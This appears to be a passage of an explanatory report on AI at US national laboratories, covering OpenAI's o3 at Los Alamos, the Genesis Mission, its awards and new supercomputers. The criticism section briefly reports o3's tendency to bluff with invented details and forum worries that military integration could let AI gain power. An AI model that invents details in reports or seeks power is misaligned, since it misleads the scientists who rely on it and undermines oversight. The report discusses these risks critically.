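### What the staff think about AI risk

Keating asked people at the laboratory about the fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, and found them relaxed about it. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, said he had no "p(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. He did not think most of his colleagues had one either, and could not remember discussing it. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, said that people wrongly imagined the laboratory was building Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run a particle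 accelerator, called the technology "just more math".

Some staff compared people who worry about AI with the Manhattan Project scientists who wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because those scientists took the danger seriously enough to calculate it and got a clear answer from the physics, while no comparable calculation exists for advanced AI.

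The staff did have other concerns. Earl Lawrence, the AI office's chief scientist, said the laboratory had to think carefully about how to train young scientists, who have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now does. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really big scale, the laboratory was not leading. Private companies had developed the technology, and the government was trying to catch up.

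Keating spoke to only a few people, mostly managers, on a visit to a secure site. Their views may not be typical of the laboratory's roughly 18,000 employees.

### Criticism and replies

News coverage of the January 2025 agreement was wary of the nuclear part. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* called it "perhaps" controversial. IFLScience's *OpenAI And Los Alamos Lab Will Use AI For Nuclear Weapon Security* pointed out that the models officially have no direct role in nuclear strategy or military decisions, but doubted this would do much to reassure skeptics. The distinction is still important because people have time to catch a mistake in a materials study but might not in a launch decision.

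Readers concerned with AI safety raised more specific objections after Keating's article appeared. In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij drew attention to the staff's lack of concern about catastrophic risk. Another worry in the discussion was that building particular models into the US military could be an especially easy way for AI to gain power. One commenter pointed out that Los Alamos mostly maintains existing weapons and that o3 was probably too weak to take over anything. Van der Weij agreed that o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but was more interested in where the integration might lead.

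Another commenter raised a more immediate concern, o3's tendency to bluff, and hoped that the laboratories used it only for tasks whose results they could check. How much bluffing matters depends on the task. Scientists can run code written by o3 on a problem with a known answer, and they can make and test a sample of a material it proposes. A summary of old nuclear test records is harder to check, because few people have both the clearance and the knowledge to notice an invented detail, and the government cannot repeat the test without breaking its own moratorium. Grider's remark about dependence adds to this concern, since people who rely on a tool every day may check it less.

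When it announced the agreement, OpenAI answered the general criticism by saying that nuclear security is "highly consequential" work that it ought to support, and that its cleared researchers would review the uses. This review is a sensible safeguard, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works. OpenAI described the Venado deployment again in December 2025 but did not report how many uses its researchers had reviewed or whether they had objected to any.

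The laboratory's officials defended the weapons work to Keating by saying that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, it should make sure they work. Webster said the purpose of building them was to prevent something stupid. These are arguments for stockpile stewardship in general, and they leave open how often o3 is wrong and how the laboratories check its answers before relying on them.

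## The Genesis Mission and the next machines, 2025 and 2026

On November 24, 2025, President Trump put DOE's weapons laboratories and its open-science laboratories into a single AI program, the Genesis Mission. In his executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. So far the program has not changed the rules on classified computing, but it has affected who gets time on DOE's newest unclassified machines.

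### What the executive order asks of DOE

The energy secretary must set up an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train foundation models on government data and to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as planning an experiment and analyzing its results. The president's science adviser leads the program across the government.

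The order gives the secretary a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

- 60 days: propose at least 20 national challenges in science and technology
- 90 days: identify the computers available at DOE and through companies
- 120 days: choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and approved companies
- 240 days: review the laboratories and factories where AI could direct experiments or production
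- 270 days, or August 21, 2026: seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge
- One year, and every year after that: report to the president on results, users and partnerships

DOE does not have to publish the annual report.

The order treats the NNSA laboratories the same as the others, and DOE's list of challenges mixes the two kinds of work. Seven of the 26 concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three are about threats from others: detecting a nuclear or radiological attack, tracing radioactive material to its source, and spotting suspicious movements of such material. The other four concern the US arsenal. DOE wants AI to search old weapons data, help run experiments, speed up safety planning at hazardous plants, and make it easier for weapons designers to hand over their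 work to the factories.

Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that Genesis takes resources that would otherwise stay scattered across the government and focuses them on one strategic objective.

### Classified data and companies

The platform cannot run on a single network, because the order requires the secretary to follow existing classification rules in running it and in giving anyone access to its data. A university team with a Genesis award therefore cannot log in to El Capitan unless its members have clearances and a reason to use it. Oak Ridge is building a separate system, the American Science Cloud, to connect DOE's computers, datasets and AI models "on the open science side", as the lab's computing director, Gina Tourassi, put it in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*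 (2026).

Unclassified models and data can still move onto a classified network, as OpenAI's o3 did. Moving anything the other way is much harder, because someone has to confirm that it contains no classified information.

The secretary must write standard partnership agreements for companies and rules on who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. Outside collaborators must comply with classification, privacy and export-control requirements, and DOE must apply the "highest standards of vetting" to anyone who wants access. These provisions don't entitle a company to see classified data, though its cleared staff can still work with such data under the usual rules. GovCIO Media reported that by May 2026 DOE had agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

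### The July 2026 awards

On July 22, 2026, DOE announced the first 278 projects selected for Genesis funding. Universities lead 168 of them, DOE's laboratories (including the NNSA's) 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). DOE still had to negotiate terms with each team before the awards became final, and it could withdraw.

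That day, the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments across more than 15 federal agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026)). DOE's program had $293 million available for research, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve both a nuclear reactor's development time and its operating costs (Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026)). If DOE spends the whole $293 million on this round, the other 277 projects will average about $840,000 each.

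DOE did not separate the NNSA laboratories from the rest in its total of 87. Los Alamos leads seven projects and is a partner in 19 more, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026). Sandia leads six and is a partner in 17 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2026). Together they lead 13, just under 5 percent of all projects, and any led by Livermore would raise the NNSA share.

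None of the seven Los Alamos titles mentions weapons. They cover nuclear fuel, materials for fusion reactors, AI-written scientific code, computer design, water prediction, and two topics in underground rock. One of the rock projects will build a foundation model of how fractures spread in the Earth's upper crust, a subject similar to research a Los Alamos team did on Venado. Most teams in this round have to test whether AI speeds up their research, so the awards may produce better public evidence on that question than the weapons program has.

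Besides money, DOE promises the winners AI models and agent software from its industry partners, and time on supercomputers at its laboratories and partner facilities. Microsoft is contributing $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, and another $20 million in engineering and other support, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026).

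### Aires Tide

The weapons side of the program had presented a result a month earlier, on June 24, when NNSA (2026) announced an experimental flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. NNSA's three laboratories had developed it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, the agency's plant for non-nuclear weapon parts. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. NNSA called both tests successful and described the vehicle as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform.

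The designers used AI, Venado and El Capitan, and the team used 3D printing. NNSA said this was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

These numbers are hard to interpret because NNSA did not give the actual cost or schedule, or identify the earlier vehicle or process used for comparison. It also did not say whether the cost included supercomputer time, which AI models were used, or what they did, so Aires Tide cannot be credited to o3. Much of the saving might come from printing parts instead of machining them. A one-off prototype is also likely to be cheaper than equipment that must meet production standards and last for decades.

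The drops show that the laboratories built something that flew, which is more than NNSA has published about most of its AI work. But NNSA released no flight data with the announcement and did not define success.

### Searching the old test records

DOE's archive contains results from classified experiments and nuclear tests, along with unclassified research, some of it still in handwritten notes, paper files and photographic film. The plan is to have AI search this material and take in new data as experiments produce it. First, someone has to digitize the old records and label them consistently. The executive order also calls for tracking where each dataset came from, which would help scientists check AI-generated answers against the original pages.

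*A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a two-page pitch from Los Alamos National Laboratory's government affairs office, proposes going further by using the laboratory's data, including "unique weapons testing data", to build AI models comparable to the most advanced ones. A model trained on the records may blend many of them into one answer that nobody can trace, whereas a search tool can point to its sources. Training might still be worthwhile for finding patterns across hundreds of tests, provided that scientists check those patterns against the original measurements.

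Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, thinks the archive search could turn up something useful. "No doubt there's interesting stuff in there they haven't found," he told Scientific American. He sees AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing, and places the Genesis plans between checking the grammar of a policy memo and letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch, which he says nobody is proposing. He mainly warns that many people treat AI as an oracle. He is particularly concerned about using it to assess a real or possible attack, when there would be little time to check an answer.

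Sokhansanj is more concerned about the effects of faster research. Work on particle accelerators or advanced factories can also help develop weapons, and faster biological research could reveal ways to make biological weapons. He suggests spending some of the Genesis money on countermeasures and on cybersecurity to keep outsiders from stealing the results. This seems sensible for a program that gathers so much valuable data in one place, even if the classified part stays on its own network.

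### Mission, Vision and Veritas

Los Alamos announced its next two large machines, Mission and Vision, in October 2025, a month before the executive order, and NNSA has since linked them to Genesis. Mission will do only classified work and will replace Crossroads, the laboratory's current machine for weapons simulations. Vision is for unclassified research in areas including materials, energy and biomedicine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says the two will have similar AI capabilities and each can serve several groups of users at once.

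Hewlett Packard Enterprise is building both with Nvidia's Vera general-purpose processors and Rubin graphics processors. Los Alamos expects each Vera processor to be more than three times as fast as those in Crossroads, with more than four times the memory per core. Each Rubin chip should have over 12 times the AI performance of the graphics processors in Venado, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026). The Rubin figure probably compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one, so ordinary physics simulations are unlikely to speed up as much. The laboratory gave no total speed for either machine in these announcements.

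In October 2025 Los Alamos expected both machines to be running in 2027. By July 2026, NNSA expected full deployment "in 2027 and 2028", without specifying which machine would come first. A small first part of Mission, called Starlight, was due at the laboratory in late 2026, with two racks of 72 Rubin chips each. The project depends on future appropriations, though NNSA (2025) pointed to $115 million that Congress had given it for AI in July 2025.

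In these announcements, neither NNSA nor Los Alamos said who would allocate time on Vision. The October announcement linked the machine to Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a program through which a laboratory funds its own scientists' ideas. In July 2026, however, Los Alamos said that a third machine, Veritas, would serve that program. According to Los Alamos, its Institutional Computing office will run Veritas and already awards time on other machines through a competitive, peer-reviewed process open to every scientist and engineer at the laboratory.

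Vision might use a similar process, or NNSA might divide Vision's computing time among the three weapons laboratories. Either way, outsiders would probably need a collaborator at Los Alamos.

### Lux: half for Genesis, half for paying users

Oak Ridge's Lux is the first supercomputer built for Genesis. It went live in November 2026, according to Amir (2026) in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Oak Ridge's target had been July. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE. The second, Discovery, is due in 2028.

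Lux has more than 4,000 AMD graphics processors in just over 500 nodes. It ranked 14th in the world in November with a score of 0.22 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, and it has a theoretical peak of 20 exaflops in the 8-bit arithmetic used to train AI. It has the same security controls as Frontier, so it can run export-controlled software but not classified work.

OLCF divides the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year equally between the Genesis Mission and paying users from the public and private sectors, with none left for INCITE. The paying users can keep their results private, and AMD will use some of their half for its own development and testing.

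Paying users must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, equivalent to running about 40 nodes continuously. The paid half is 875,000 node-hours over the same period, enough for five minimum-size customers, or fewer after AMD takes its share. Interested organizations contact OLCF to discuss the application process. Companies that pay for time through INCITE, by contrast, go through peer review.

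### Argonne's proposed center

Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes two Genesis machines, Equinox and Solstice, as still in the planning stages and intended for research that supports the Genesis Mission. The laboratory is planning them with Nvidia and has said that scientists will use them to train models "for open science" (Argonne National Laboratory), but that phrase does not establish who will choose the users.

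In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities for ideas on a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation with computing on the scale of 100,000 graphics processors, about 25 times as many as Lux has. Nvidia has agreed to supply chips as an "anchor partner", according to Smith (2026) in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. Argonne wants private investors to pay for most of the center and estimates that the first 18 months will cost at least $6 billion, ten times what El Capitan cost.

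Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that Argonne sought organizations that might use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve computing capacity, as well as advice on how to govern the center and allocate its time. At the time of the request, Argonne had not decided whether to allocate time through open competition, to Genesis projects, through reserved shares for industry, or through some combination of these.

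| Machine | Status | Who gets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | First part due late 2026, the rest in 2027 or 2028 | NNSA laboratories, for classified work |
| Vision | Due in 2027 or 2028 | Unclassified research; no allocating body named |
| Veritas | Due alongside Mission and Vision | Los Alamos's internal research program |
| Lux | Open since November 2026 | Half Genesis, half AMD and paying users |
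| Equinox and Solstice | In planning | Genesis research; method of selection not given |
| Argonne's proposed center | Request for ideas, July 2026 | Undecided |

### Do the new routes reduce open competition?

The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), which represents 112 research computing organizations, supports the center but wants safeguards for access. In its reply to Argonne, CASC (2026) warned that the center would fall short if access were "slow, opaque, or reachable only by institutions with the staff and budget" to manage it. It asked Argonne to keep access affordable for academics and students, including those at smaller universities, and to let groups of institutions reserve capacity together. Many CASC members stand to gain because they run the kind of regional computing services that the coalition wants Argonne to use.

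The terms for Lux support a broader objection about who gets access. INCITE is open to any field, but Genesis applicants have to fit national priorities, and paying customers on Lux mainly need money. Some of the meritorious teams that INCITE turned away for 2026 could presumably have used a machine like Lux.

DOE's main argument for the new partnerships is speed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in May 2026 that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines itself. In the partnerships, he said, "we don't go through a long process", GovCIO Media reported. Oak Ridge leases Lux instead of buying it and provides the space, power, cooling and data, while AMD shares the investment. Even with the delay, Lux opened about 13 months after DOE announced it.

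DOE can also point out that Genesis has its own competition. Reviewers judged the July proposals on merit, and universities lead 60 percent of the winning projects. INCITE has also kept its share of the older machines. ALCF's *Allocation Programs and Awards* still describes it as the primary route to large amounts of DOE supercomputer time. Argonne lists Aurora among the machines that support Genesis, but Genesis projects can run there in time outside INCITE's share.

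So far, the new routes seem to have added computing time without taking any from open competition. Lux is also fairly small for traditional simulation, with about a sixth of Frontier's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic. But the objection becomes stronger as the new machines get larger and the old ones age. How DOE allocates Discovery will matter more to INCITE's users than Lux does. At Argonne, even a guaranteed tenth of the proposed center would be 10,000 graphics processors, more than twice as many as Lux has in total.
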